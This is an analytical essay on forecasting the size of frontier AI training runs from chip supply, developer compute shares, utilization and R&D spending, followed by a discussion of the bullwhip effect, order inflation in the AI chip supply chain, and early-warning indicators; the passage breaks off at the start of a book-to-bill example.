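OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilization, the whole fleet would perform about 5×10^20 FLOP per second, or about 4×10^27 FLOP in 90 days. That is eight times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run, but OpenAI would have to stop serving users and running experiments to reach it. A final run that used 7% of the fleet's annual output at that utilization would total about 10^27 FLOP.

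Seven percent of the fleet's annual compute equals 28% of the fleet running for 90 days, or about 480,000 H100e. The largest known site in December 2025 held 470,000 H100e.

The example assumes OpenAI had its end-of-year fleet all year, but the fleet began 2025 at roughly 386,000 H100e. If it grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 900,000 H100e over the year, and 7% of the compute it provided was about 6×10^26 FLOP. That is close to the estimate for Grok 4, which is some evidence that the formula gives sensible answers.

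### How many chips are running, and for whom

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of them were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

There is little evidence on the delay between the recorded sale of a chip and its use. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months after a machine was delivered to start earning money from it, and by late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". But the full delay can be longer, because a chip designer can record a sale when a server maker receives the chips, before any cloud company has the machine. Overheating racks also held up many of Nvidia's early Blackwell systems for months in 2025. For these reasons, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*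 (2026) allows for a delay of half a quarter to two quarters.

The fraction installed also depends on how fast sales are growing. With a three-month delay, about a quarter of all chips are waiting to be installed if the stock triples every year, and about a sixth if it doubles. A slowdown in sales reaches data centers late and less sharply, because the backlog of uninstalled chips shrinks at the same time.

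Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers had at the end of 2025. The last column below divides each estimate by 16 million and by 12 million.

| Developer | H100e (median) | 90% interval | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
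| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | – | 38–51% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together come to 22–30%, in line with the 20–30% that Epoch AI gave in May.

OpenAI's figure is one of the better ones because the company disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it rents, which rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that each year's new capacity powered Nvidia's chip models in the proportions Nvidia was selling them. It then checked the result against the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100e at market rental prices. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending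 implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000.

Anthropic's figure mostly comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI has reasons to misstate a rival's capacity, and the memo's figure puts Anthropic at about 75% of OpenAI's power, while its reported spending was only 42% of OpenAI's. For DeepMind and Meta's lab, it is hard to estimate how much of the parent company's fleet they use. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but it says that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Meta uses a large part of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. Knowing which company bought the chips is therefore of limited help in estimating a lab's compute.

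### How much goes to the final run

OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* suggests that final training runs used only a small part of the R&D half. It compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share going to final runs |
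|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 – Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Q3 2024 – Q2 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The figures for the two Chinese companies' total spending come from their listing documents. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs. It divided the FLOP used to train each released model by the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilization to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50–3.00 an hour. By the same method, a run of 10^27 FLOP at 30% utilization would cost $1.4–2.8 billion. Because developers pay for a model's research some months before releasing it, Epoch AI compared each spending period with the models released one quarter later.

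The three shares average about 15%. The worked example uses 7%, about half of that, because half of OpenAI's compute went to inference.

The table gives shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle between jobs and when something fails, so a dollar of final training probably buys more FLOP than a dollar of experiments. That would make the final runs' share of computation higher than their share of spending. But the percentages cover all the models a company released in the period, so the largest single run must have received less.

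MiniMax's figure is also uncertain because it depends heavily on one video model. Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training compute, and Epoch AI estimates that the model cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two. Z.ai doesn't fit Epoch AI's idea that companies behind the frontier might spend less on experiments because they can copy what works, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

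The stock market filings of larger developers have so far been less helpful on this point. According to SpaceX's prospectus, depreciation on its GPUs rose by $1.67 billion in 2025, and R&D spending on "infrastructure and cloud computing" rose by $1.44 billion. Epoch AI could use these figures to put a rough limit on how much compute xAI rented, but the figures combine cloud bills with the cost of buildings and networks and don't separate final runs from experiments.

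Inference can also absorb much of a growing fleet. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on R&D. In 2025 it spent $16.3 billion, including about $8 billion on R&D. Total spending grew 2.4-fold, but R&D spending grew only 1.6-fold. An analyst who knew OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill and assumed a constant split would have expected about $12 billion of R&D spending, rather than the actual $8 billion or so.

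Some inference runs on chips that would never be available for training. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that could amount to another 25% of OpenAI's fleet, but OpenAI may have no say over how Microsoft uses them. The estimate of 1.7 million probably leaves these chips out, as a forecast of training runs should.

### Speed, utilization and reinforcement learning

Epoch AI defines H100e by peak 8-bit speed, 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, which is twice the 16-bit speed. This choice hardly affects the chip count, because Nvidia's newer chips have roughly the same ratio between the two speeds. But a forecaster who multiplies by the 8-bit speed when the developer trained in 16-bit will double the FLOP estimate. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit training for the Chinese models unless the developer had said otherwise, and only one model in its sample, MiniMax-M2, used 8-bit.

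For pretraining, Epoch AI assumes utilization of 15–35%, so the 30% in the worked example is near the top of the range. Utilization is lower for reinforcement learning because much of the time goes to inference, as the model generates attempts at tasks. Epoch AI puts it at 5–20% in the article's main text and 1–10% in its appendix.

This matters more as developers do more reinforcement learning. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining in scale for Grok 4. Suppose a run spends equal FLOP on each, at 30% utilization for pretraining and 10% for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then takes three-quarters of the chip time, average utilization falls to 15%, and the same chips produce half as many FLOP as the worked example assumes. The commenter also argued that this catch-up could happen only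 once. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute.

### Which factor adds the most uncertainty

| Factor | Worked example | Plausible range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 20 million H100e | 17–23 million | 1.4 |
| Fraction installed | 80% | 60–80% | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's share | 11% | 10–15% | 1.5 |
| Fraction of fleet in the run | 28% | 20–100% | 5 |
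| Peak speed (FLOP per second) | 0.99×10^15 | 0.99–1.98×10^15 | 2 |
| Utilization | 30% | 15–35% | 2.3 |
| Duration | 90 days | 90–120 days | 1.3 |

The range for chips sold allows for a 15% error, about the size of the largest error in Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's shipments. The low end for the fraction of the fleet assumes OpenAI's 2024 share of R&D spending, and the high end is the whole fleet. The range for duration follows *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post that puts outside estimates of the largest runs at three to four months. A developer could train for longer, up to about nine months, which Epoch AI considers economic.

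For OpenAI, the power disclosure replaces the first three factors with a single estimate whose 90% interval is 1.25–2.19 million H100e. If that range and the last four in the table are independent, the combined range is roughly eightfold, and the fraction of the fleet used for the run accounts for about 60% of the variance on a logarithmic scale. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so an eightfold range equals about 15 months of growth.

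Better chip counts would do little to narrow estimates of a training run's size. The largest uncertainty is how much of its computing capacity the developer will use for the run, which a few people there decide, sometimes only months before it starts. A forecaster learns more about that decision from the developer's hiring, leaks and past behavior than from any supplier.

Geography somewhat limits how much of its fleet a developer can use for one training run. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, so a run on its whole fleet would have to cover many sites. During pretraining, the chips have to exchange results constantly, which is much harder between cities than inside one building. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, since one site can generate attempts and send the finished text to another. If pretraining has to stay on one site, the largest site limits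 the size of the run. Colossus 2, at 1.475 million H100e, could do about 3.4×10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilization, nearly as much as OpenAI's entire fleet could at the end of 2025. If developers can pretrain well across several sites, as Microsoft intends, the limit is the size of the fleet, and satellite images of the largest site become a worse guide to how large a run could be.

### Why training can grow while chip supply slows

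OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI grew faster than the total by taking a larger share of it. Developers can keep outgrowing the total as long as other users still hold a share that can shift to them.

Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and pass 80% within five. If the world total grew more slowly while the two companies kept quadrupling their compute, they would reach the limit of the world's supply sooner.

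| Growth of the world's stock | Growth of the two developers | Years until 20% becomes 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 4× a year | 5.6 |
| 2.5× a year | 4× a year | 3.4 |
| 2× a year | 4× a year | 2.3 |

Someone watching only chip orders would see a slowdown in the last row at once, but the two companies' fleets could keep quadrupling for more than two years, long enough to train at least one more generation of models. A forecaster who took slower orders as a sign of smaller training runs would raise a false alarm.

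The five developers in the earlier table already have 38–51% of the compute between them, so at the growth rates in the first row they would reach 100% in about two to three and a half years. In practice their share would stop growing well short of 100%, because other companies hold much of the remaining compute under long contracts, and Google and Meta need theirs for search, advertising and cloud customers.

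The first signs of competition for the remaining compute have appeared. GPU rental prices had risen about 30% in 2026 by May, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the likeliest cause. Anthropic gained compute from xAI by renting Colossus 1, which required no new chips. Google has since agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month. Unlike chip orders, rental prices and deals like these show which developer is gaining share.

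Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, continuing to quadruple training compute each year would require spending on chips and data centers to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Training compute would still grow if spending stayed flat, because developers would add chips every year and each generation is faster than the last.

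A developer can also make a training run larger by using more of its existing fleet, as OpenAI may have done in 2026. In the worked example, going from 28% of the fleet to all of it would make the run 3.6 times larger.

### From a larger run to a better model

Cotra and Denain of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times faster in February 2026. Chip sales showed no matching jump. A drop of 0.1 in the loss would take about four and a half years at the earlier rate and under eight months at the new one.

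The comparison covers 13 models tested on the same code, which OpenAI kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-4 assigned the correct next token a probability of about 40% (geometric mean), and the later model about 47%. Pachocki expects further large gains in ability at a loss of 0.68–0.70.

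The size of the acceleration depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten times. Anthropic's loss, which Kaplan published in December and which is measured on different test data, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small and that the chart may not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

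More compute alone can't explain a steady sevenfold acceleration. If OpenAI's pretraining runs had been growing fivefold a year before 2026, they would now have to be growing about 78,000-fold a year, even on the generous assumption that every fivefold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same amount. Either its pretraining had barely grown before, or something other than compute improved.

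gw argues for the first explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so it had both unused research and a stock of chips much larger than its last big pretraining run needed. In about March 2026 it released the results of those two years at once, in a model with the code name Spud, and then probably trained several larger models in quick succession. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, only that other explanations have to beat it. Mowshowitz's reading of the chart fits, since there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later.

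If gw is right, the chip data gave a partial warning. By the end of 2025, anyone could have estimated that OpenAI had enough chips for a pretraining run far larger than any it was known to have done, but no one could have predicted from the orders that the run would happen in early 2026.

The second explanation is better methods and data, which no supply chain would reveal. Raschka suggests that some of the gains may come from mundane choices, such as how much code to include in the training data. Including more code would directly help on a code-based test. The two explanations could both be true.

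The acceleration in loss also hasn't shown up in broader measures of ability. According to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index, which both combine many tests, has a break in trend in early 2026. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as step-by-step reasoning, a skill that raises scores on these indices but that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

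Reinforcement learning can raise ability with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) measures the effect for models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as the best open models improved overall (95% interval 35–75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models. If it does, roughly half of recent progress came from sources other than better prediction.

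Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to forecast ability from compute without estimating the size of any one run. They use METR's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a person) that a model completes half the time. In their model, ability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and algorithms improve as developers spend more compute on experiments. From 2019 to 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates. It follows that:

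- Future growth of time horizon = future growth of R&D compute × (past growth of time horizon ÷ past growth of R&D compute)

If the growth rate of R&D compute halves, the growth rate of time horizons halves too. A test of one part of this claim used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay roughly the same and only the size changes. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. The relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the paper doesn't present the test as decisive.

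Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, models would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the past trend continued. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the past trend.

This model suits forecasters working from chip orders because it uses total R&D compute, so they don't need to estimate the fraction of the fleet in the final run, the most uncertain factor in the table. They still have to estimate how compute is split between R&D and inference. The model also assumes that compute, rather than the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. If AI systems become good enough at research to get much more out of each experiment, capabilities could grow faster than R&D compute would predict, and slower chip orders would be a poor reason to expect slower progress.

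## How orders exaggerate demand: the bullwhip effect

Chip orders can fall even when buyers need as many chips as before, and they can rise much faster than demand. Supply chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect. The name comes from Procter & Gamble, whose executives noticed the effect in orders for Pampers diapers. Babies used diapers at a steady rate, but distributors' orders varied more than the executives expected, and the company's own orders to suppliers such as 3M varied even more.

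*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) defines the bullwhip effect as a company's orders having a larger variance than its sales. The swings tend to grow with each step up the chain. Toolmakers such as ASML are at the top of the AI supply chain, so the orders they receive, which give the earliest warning, are likely to be the most distorted.

Earlier researchers attributed the bullwhip effect to poor judgment. In the "beer game", a classroom exercise, players run four linked businesses and see only their neighbor's orders. They tend to order too much because they forget about goods already on the way. Lee and colleagues showed that rational companies produce the effect too, so skilled planners at Microsoft or Nvidia don't rule it out.

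### Four causes

Lee and colleagues begin with an ideal buyer that reorders each period exactly what it sold in the last one. This buyer doesn't use past demand to forecast, can always get supplies after a fixed wait, pays no fixed cost per order and faces a constant price. Dropping these conditions one at a time gives the four causes of the bullwhip effect.

The first cause is forecast updating. Suppose a cloud company needs 100,000 chips a quarter and waits four quarters for delivery. Its need rises to 110,000, and it expects the new level to last. It orders 110,000 chips plus an extra 10,000 for each of the four quarters already in the pipeline, or 150,000. A 10% rise in demand has become a 50% rise in orders. If demand then stays at 110,000, the next order falls back to 110,000, a 27% drop for the chip designer.

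Order batching has a similar effect. Placing an order takes time and money, so buyers often combine several periods' needs into one order. If four buyers each need 25 units a quarter, order once a year and take turns, the supplier receives orders for 100 units every quarter. If they all order in the same quarter, it receives orders for 400 units and then nothing for the next three quarters. HBM, with its yearly talks, is closer to the second case, so a jump in memory commitments each autumn may reflect the timing of those talks more than any change in demand.

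Price changes give buyers a reason to stock up. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a buyer fills its warehouse to 100 units when the price is low, then orders nothing for three periods until its stock falls below 30. For AI companies, the more likely reason to buy early is fear of higher prices. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory products, expects memory prices to keep climbing and doubts that supply will match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Buyers who believe this forecast have a reason to order 2028's memory now. The motive is weaker for logic wafers, because C.C. Wei has said that TSMC won't copy the memory makers' pricing, according to a news report reposted on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum.

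The last cause is rationing. Buyers who expect a supplier to deliver only part of each order ask for more than they need.

### Why longer lead times make it worse

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, calculated how much forecast updating amplifies demand. In their model, a retailer forecasts demand by averaging the last *p* periods. Each period it orders enough to cover expected demand over a lead time of *L* periods. If demand in each period is independent of the others, then:

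- Var(orders) ÷ Var(demand) ≥ 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

Their book chapter *The Bullwhip Effect* also gives the derivation. Each period, the newest demand figure replaces the oldest in the average, which moves the forecast by the difference between them divided by *p*. The stock target moves by *L* times as much. Without safety stock, the order is therefore (1 + *L*/*p*) times the newest figure minus *L*/*p* times the oldest. Because the two figures are independent, the variance of the order is (1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² times the variance of demand, which multiplies out to the formula. Safety stock can only increase the variance of the order, so the formula gives a minimum.

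With an averaging window *p* of 8 periods, orders have at least 2.5 times the variance of demand when the lead time *L* is 4 periods, and at least 5 times when it is 8. The standard deviation of orders, or the typical size of a swing, is therefore at least about 1.6 and 2.2 times that of demand. Only the ratio of *L* to *p* matters, so a buyer whose lead time doubles can keep the effect constant by averaging over twice as much history, but that is hard to do in a market where last year's figures are already out of date.

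Chen and colleagues assume one retailer, one manufacturer, a fixed lead time, free returns of excess stock, a supplier that can always deliver, and demand that varies around a constant average. The AI chip market breaks most of these assumptions. The minimum ratio of order variance to demand variance falls when high demand in one period tends to persist into the next. For example, if 90% of any departure from average demand carries over to the next period, the minimum falls from 5 to about 3.3.

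Lee and colleagues found the opposite in their model, where persistent demand causes the amplification and independent demand causes none. The results differ because their buyer knows how demand behaves and ignores a jump that won't last, while Chen and colleagues' retailer reacts to every jump, including random noise. Real buyers probably do some of both. The figures of 2.5 and 5 show why long lead times are a problem, but a forecaster shouldn't use them to discount actual chip orders.

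### Shortage gaming

Suppose a buyer needs 100 units and expects to receive half of whatever it orders. It orders 200 and receives 100. Once the supplier can fill orders in full, the buyer cancels the extra 100, halving its order even though it still needs 100 units.

*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, a companion article that Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang also published in 1997, describes how Hewlett-Packard rationed LaserJet III printers when it couldn't make enough of them. Orders surged, and its managers couldn't tell how many were genuine. When the company lifted the limits, many resellers cancelled their orders, leaving it with excess stock and unnecessary capacity that cost millions of dollars.

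Gaming can also escalate over repeated rounds of rationing. In the next example, four buyers each need 100 units, and a supplier that can make only 300 divides those units in proportion to orders. Each buyer assumes that the next round of rationing will be as severe as the last.

| Round | Real need | Orders | Capacity | Shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Buyers order what they need | 400 | 400 | 300 | 300 |
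| 2. Buyers expect to get 75% | 400 | 533 | 300 | 300 |
| 3. Buyers expect to get 56% | 400 | 711 | 300 | 300 |
| 4. Capacity grows and rationing ends | 400 | 400 | 450 | 400 |

Orders rise by 78% over the first three rounds, even though no one needs or receives more. They then fall by 44% in the fourth round, while shipments rise by a third.

The risk of receiving everything they order discourages buyers from inflating orders without limit. In Lee and colleagues' formal model, buyers must pay for any surplus they receive and don't know how much the supplier will produce, but they still order more than they would if supply were unlimited. Free cancellation reduces the risk of ordering too much, and Lee and colleagues warn that order data can then have "little or even negative" value to the supplier.

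### Orders measure one thing, shipments another

| | During a shortage | When supply is ample |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Demand plus gaming | Demand plus swings from restocking |
| Shipments | The supplier's capacity | Demand plus changes in buyers' stocks |

During a shortage, neither orders nor shipments measure demand. TechSpot, citing The Information, reported that TSMC had turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more production, and that Wei had told investors that capacity for the most advanced chips was only a third of demand. Orders would be three times capacity if true demand were that high and customers ordered only what they needed, but also if true demand equaled capacity and every customer tripled its order.

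A forecaster estimating next year's AI compute should therefore rely on capacity and shipments for as long as the shortage is likely to last, because a 50% larger order book would not produce any more chips. Orders are more useful for judging how long suppliers can keep selling everything they make, which matters because growth in chip supply could slow once real demand no longer exceeds capacity. Making that judgment requires estimating how much of the order book reflects real demand.

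Shipments can also be misleading, as Nvidia's stored H200s were. In late 1994, phone distributors feared a shortage and bought far more Motorola handsets than they needed. Motorola reported record quarterly earnings, but its share price fell almost 10% when investors realized how many phones were unsold.

### Evidence from company records

Researchers disagree about how common the bullwhip effect is. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compared the variance of the goods US industries took in with that of their sales. Wholesale industries amplified demand, but most retail and manufacturing industries didn't. Industries with more seasonal demand were less likely to amplify it, probably because a company that knows a holiday rush is coming can build up stock gradually. Phone makers have strong seasonal peaks, but AI chip buyers don't seem to, so the AI chip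 market looks more like the industries that amplify.

In *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, Bray and Mendelson (2012) report that Cachon and colleagues found that 61 of 75 industries amplified demand when they removed seasonal patterns, compared with 39 when they left them in. Bray and Mendelson then looked at individual companies, using quarterly accounts from 1974 to 2008. Their abstract gives a sample of 4,689 public US companies, but the final dataset had 4,297.

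About 65% of the companies amplified demand. On average, the variance of a company's orders exceeded the variance of its demand by 15.8%, and the median was 6.7%. For electronic equipment, the category that includes chipmakers, the average was about 29%. When Bray and Mendelson pooled companies into broader and broader industries, the overall average fell from 15.8% to 5.5%, 1.2% and finally −1.7%. Companies' errors tend to cancel out in industry totals, but seasonal swings don't, which may explain why Cachon and colleagues found so little amplification.

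Both studies lacked data on orders and used production instead. Bray and Mendelson calculated production as sales plus the change in inventory. An order that a buyer places and then cancels never appears in that figure, so the studies probably understate shortage gaming. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* compares buyers directly with their suppliers, linking 5,494 US companies between 1976 and 2009. Its average amplification ratio is 1.90, much larger than Bray and Mendelson's, but it also relies on financial accounts.

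The most relevant evidence on orders themselves comes from chipmaking tools. In *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues (2005) followed one of the world's largest chipmakers and its 78 equipment suppliers from September 1999 to July 2001. The chipmaker gave suppliers "soft orders", non-binding forecasts of the machines it would buy, two years or more ahead, but it usually did not commit to a purchase until three to six months before delivery. Of 3,031 soft orders, only 53.2% became firm orders.

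Each type of machine had only one supplier, so the chipmaker couldn't have placed duplicate orders with competitors. It could exaggerate its demand only by asking for more machines than it went on to buy. It had good reason to do so, since industry observers estimated that a one-hour delay in adding factory capacity cost more than $100,000. But some of the cancellations probably reflected a real fall in demand, because the study period included the end of the dot-com boom.

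Terwiesch and colleagues also found that suppliers punished the chipmaker for cancelling many orders by delivering later, especially when the industry was booming. The chipmaker in turn punished late suppliers by cancelling more orders with them. In *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues estimated that suppliers treated a cancellation as about twice as costly as a delay, and holding unsold goods as about three times as costly as a delay. Suppliers therefore waited before starting work on soft orders.

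The 53% conversion rate comes from one buyer in one cycle. It is a better guide to turbine reservations and letters of intent than to prepaid or take-or-pay contracts. Forecasters also can't use it as a fixed discount, because the share of soft orders that become firm depends on how the buyer and supplier have treated each other.

### Is the AI chip market different?

TSMC has few enough large customers that Wei can ask them about their plans. In January 2026 he told investors that he was "very nervous" about spending $52–56 billion on new capacity, and that he had spent three or four months asking customers, and their customers, whether demand was real (Stratechery). He was "quite satisfied" with the answers (Reuters, *AI bull case gets its biggest booster*). Lee and colleagues similarly recommend that suppliers look past orders to sales further down the chain.

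But cloud companies' plans depend on a few AI developers. Constellation Research's *TSMC* lists debt, overcapacity and the spending promises of OpenAI and Anthropic among the concerns about the buildout. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all overestimate Anthropic's growth, all three will give Wei the same mistaken answer. With so few buyers, errors are also less likely to cancel out.

Deposits already discourage phantom orders. Wccftech's *TSMC's Chip Demand Is So Gigantic That Customers Are Willing to Pay* reports that some customers also pay premiums of up to 100% for rushed production at TSMC, according to a JPMorgan analyst. A company is unlikely to pay double for chips it plans to cancel. But it might pay double for chips it needs urgently this year, so the premium is weak evidence of demand in 2028.

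How suppliers ration also affects the incentive to inflate orders. *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double* (Wang, 2026) describes a company that stopped accepting new customers because it couldn't fully supply its existing ones. A newcomer would gain nothing there by doubling its order. Lee and colleagues suggest allocating scarce goods by past sales, which also reduces the incentive to inflate orders. But existing customers may then keep buying chips they don't need in order to protect their place.

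Customers can't easily place duplicate orders for 3 nm wafers with a second foundry. According to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), companies finalize most chip designs one to three years ahead, and Samsung and Intel lag TSMC at 3 nm. Duplicate orders are easier to place for memory and packaging, where customers can choose between suppliers.

Nvidia's roughly annual chip generations can discourage hoarding, because a better chip will arrive within a year or so. But they can also bunch orders, since buyers may hold back before a launch or order two generations at once and then cancel the older one.

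AI chips also differ from diapers because their owners keep them for years. Ignoring replacements, an owner whose fleet doubles from one million chips to two million and then to four million buys one million chips in the first year and two million in the second. If the fleet grows by 40% in the third year, the owner buys 1.6 million. Orders fall by 20% even though the fleet is still growing quickly and no buyer has inflated its orders.

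Lead times are also getting longer. *半导体设备景气依旧？* (宋, 2026) relays Korean reports that chipmakers are competing to sign contracts one to two years earlier than usual, for tools that will arrive in three years. These early orders may reflect real plans for new factories, but they require chipmakers to guess demand further ahead. They also pull orders into 2026 that would normally come later, which makes growth in tool orders look faster than growth in planned capacity.

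### Signs of double ordering in 2026

There is no direct public evidence of large-scale duplicate orders for AI chips in 2026, but they are hard to rule out, because buyers don't publish their orders by supplier and duplicates usually become visible only when buyers cancel them.

Rental prices give some indirect evidence that demand is real. In March, Chiam and colleagues reported that on-demand prices were still rising for Nvidia's Hopper chips, by then almost two generations old. They had asked every specialist AI cloud company they knew for a small cluster and found everything booked. If many buyers had been hoarding chips, some would probably have offered the spare ones for rent. This isn't conclusive, though, because a customer with a long contract can leave rented chips idle.

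In November, *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that manufacturers had raised prices months after customers signed contracts, and that financial firms still paid. A price rise of that size would have given the firms a good excuse to drop inflated orders, which suggests that their orders reflected real demand.

Other buyers clearly did order too much. According to Chiam and colleagues, Apple, MediaTek and Qualcomm had placed orders for 2026 that assumed phone sales would grow by a few percent, but signs already pointed to a decline of more than 10%. If the companies planned for 3% growth and sales fell by 12%, their orders would be about 17% too high. The excess looks like the result of an outdated forecast rather than gaming.

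Demand for ordinary memory may also be weakening. Pritchard (2026), in *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Purism to Buy as Few as Five Chips*, reported in late November that TrendForce saw a slowdown in purchases, even though the shortage had driven the computer maker Purism to look for chips on eBay. Buyers may be using up stocks they bought early or be unable to afford more. Neither explanation is much evidence about HBM, which has its own contracts.

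A better test of whether customers have been inflating their orders may come in 2027, when TrendForce expects the packaging shortage to ease slightly as TSMC expands CoWoS capacity by more than 60%. If they have, cancellations should rise as rationing eases, even while shipments are still growing.

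## Order data in past semiconductor cycles

Analysts were tracking chip orders each time the industry came out of a shortage. Those episodes give some idea of how much warning order data might provide if demand for AI chips fell, although earlier booms involved many more kinds of buyer.

### Scoring a warning indicator

In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart set a threshold for each of several economic series and treated a crossing as a warning of a currency crisis within 24 months. If a crisis followed in that time, the warning was a hit, and if not, it was a false alarm. A looser threshold catches more crises but produces more false alarms.

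Suppose 20 of 100 months fall in the year before a downturn, and an order indicator crosses its threshold in 12 of those 20 months and in 16 of the other 80. Its hit rate is 60% and its false alarm rate is 20%, but only 12 of its 28 warnings, or 43%, fall in the year before a downturn, because such months are uncommon.

The best threshold depends on what it costs to act on a warning. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, derived a rule for bank regulators. If *p* is the probability of a crisis, loosening the threshold is worthwhile as long as:

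- Rise in hit rate ÷ rise in false alarm rate > (1 − *p*)/*p* × cost of acting ÷ net loss avoided

With *p* at 20%, the first factor on the right is 4. If acting costs a tenth of the net loss it avoids, each one-point rise in the false alarm rate must come with a rise of at least 0.4 points in the hit rate. When the costs are unknown, Drehmann and Juselius plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold and measure the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 for a useless indicator and 1 for a perfect one.

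*Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013) argues that warnings should arrive one to five years before a crisis and persist once they start. It finds that one measure of debt worked best well before a crisis and another worked best close to one. Chip forecasters may likewise need different signals for different lead times.

An indicator should also predict well on data it was not fitted to. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* fitted its models to 15 countries' figures up to 2010 and tested them on later years. The indicator also has to predict better than a simple extension of the past trend, which a forecaster can make without it.

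### The book-to-bill ratio

The best-known order indicator in the chip industry is the book-to-bill ratio, which divides the orders a company receives by the sales it bills. Until 2017 the trade association SEMI published a monthly ratio for North American makers of chip equipment. A ratio of 1.05 meant $105 of orders for every $100 billed (SEMI, 2016). SEMI used three-month averages, which smooth out uneven orders but delay the signal.

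In the following example, a toolmaker's monthly orders fall from $100 million to $60 million in April, and its billings follow in October.

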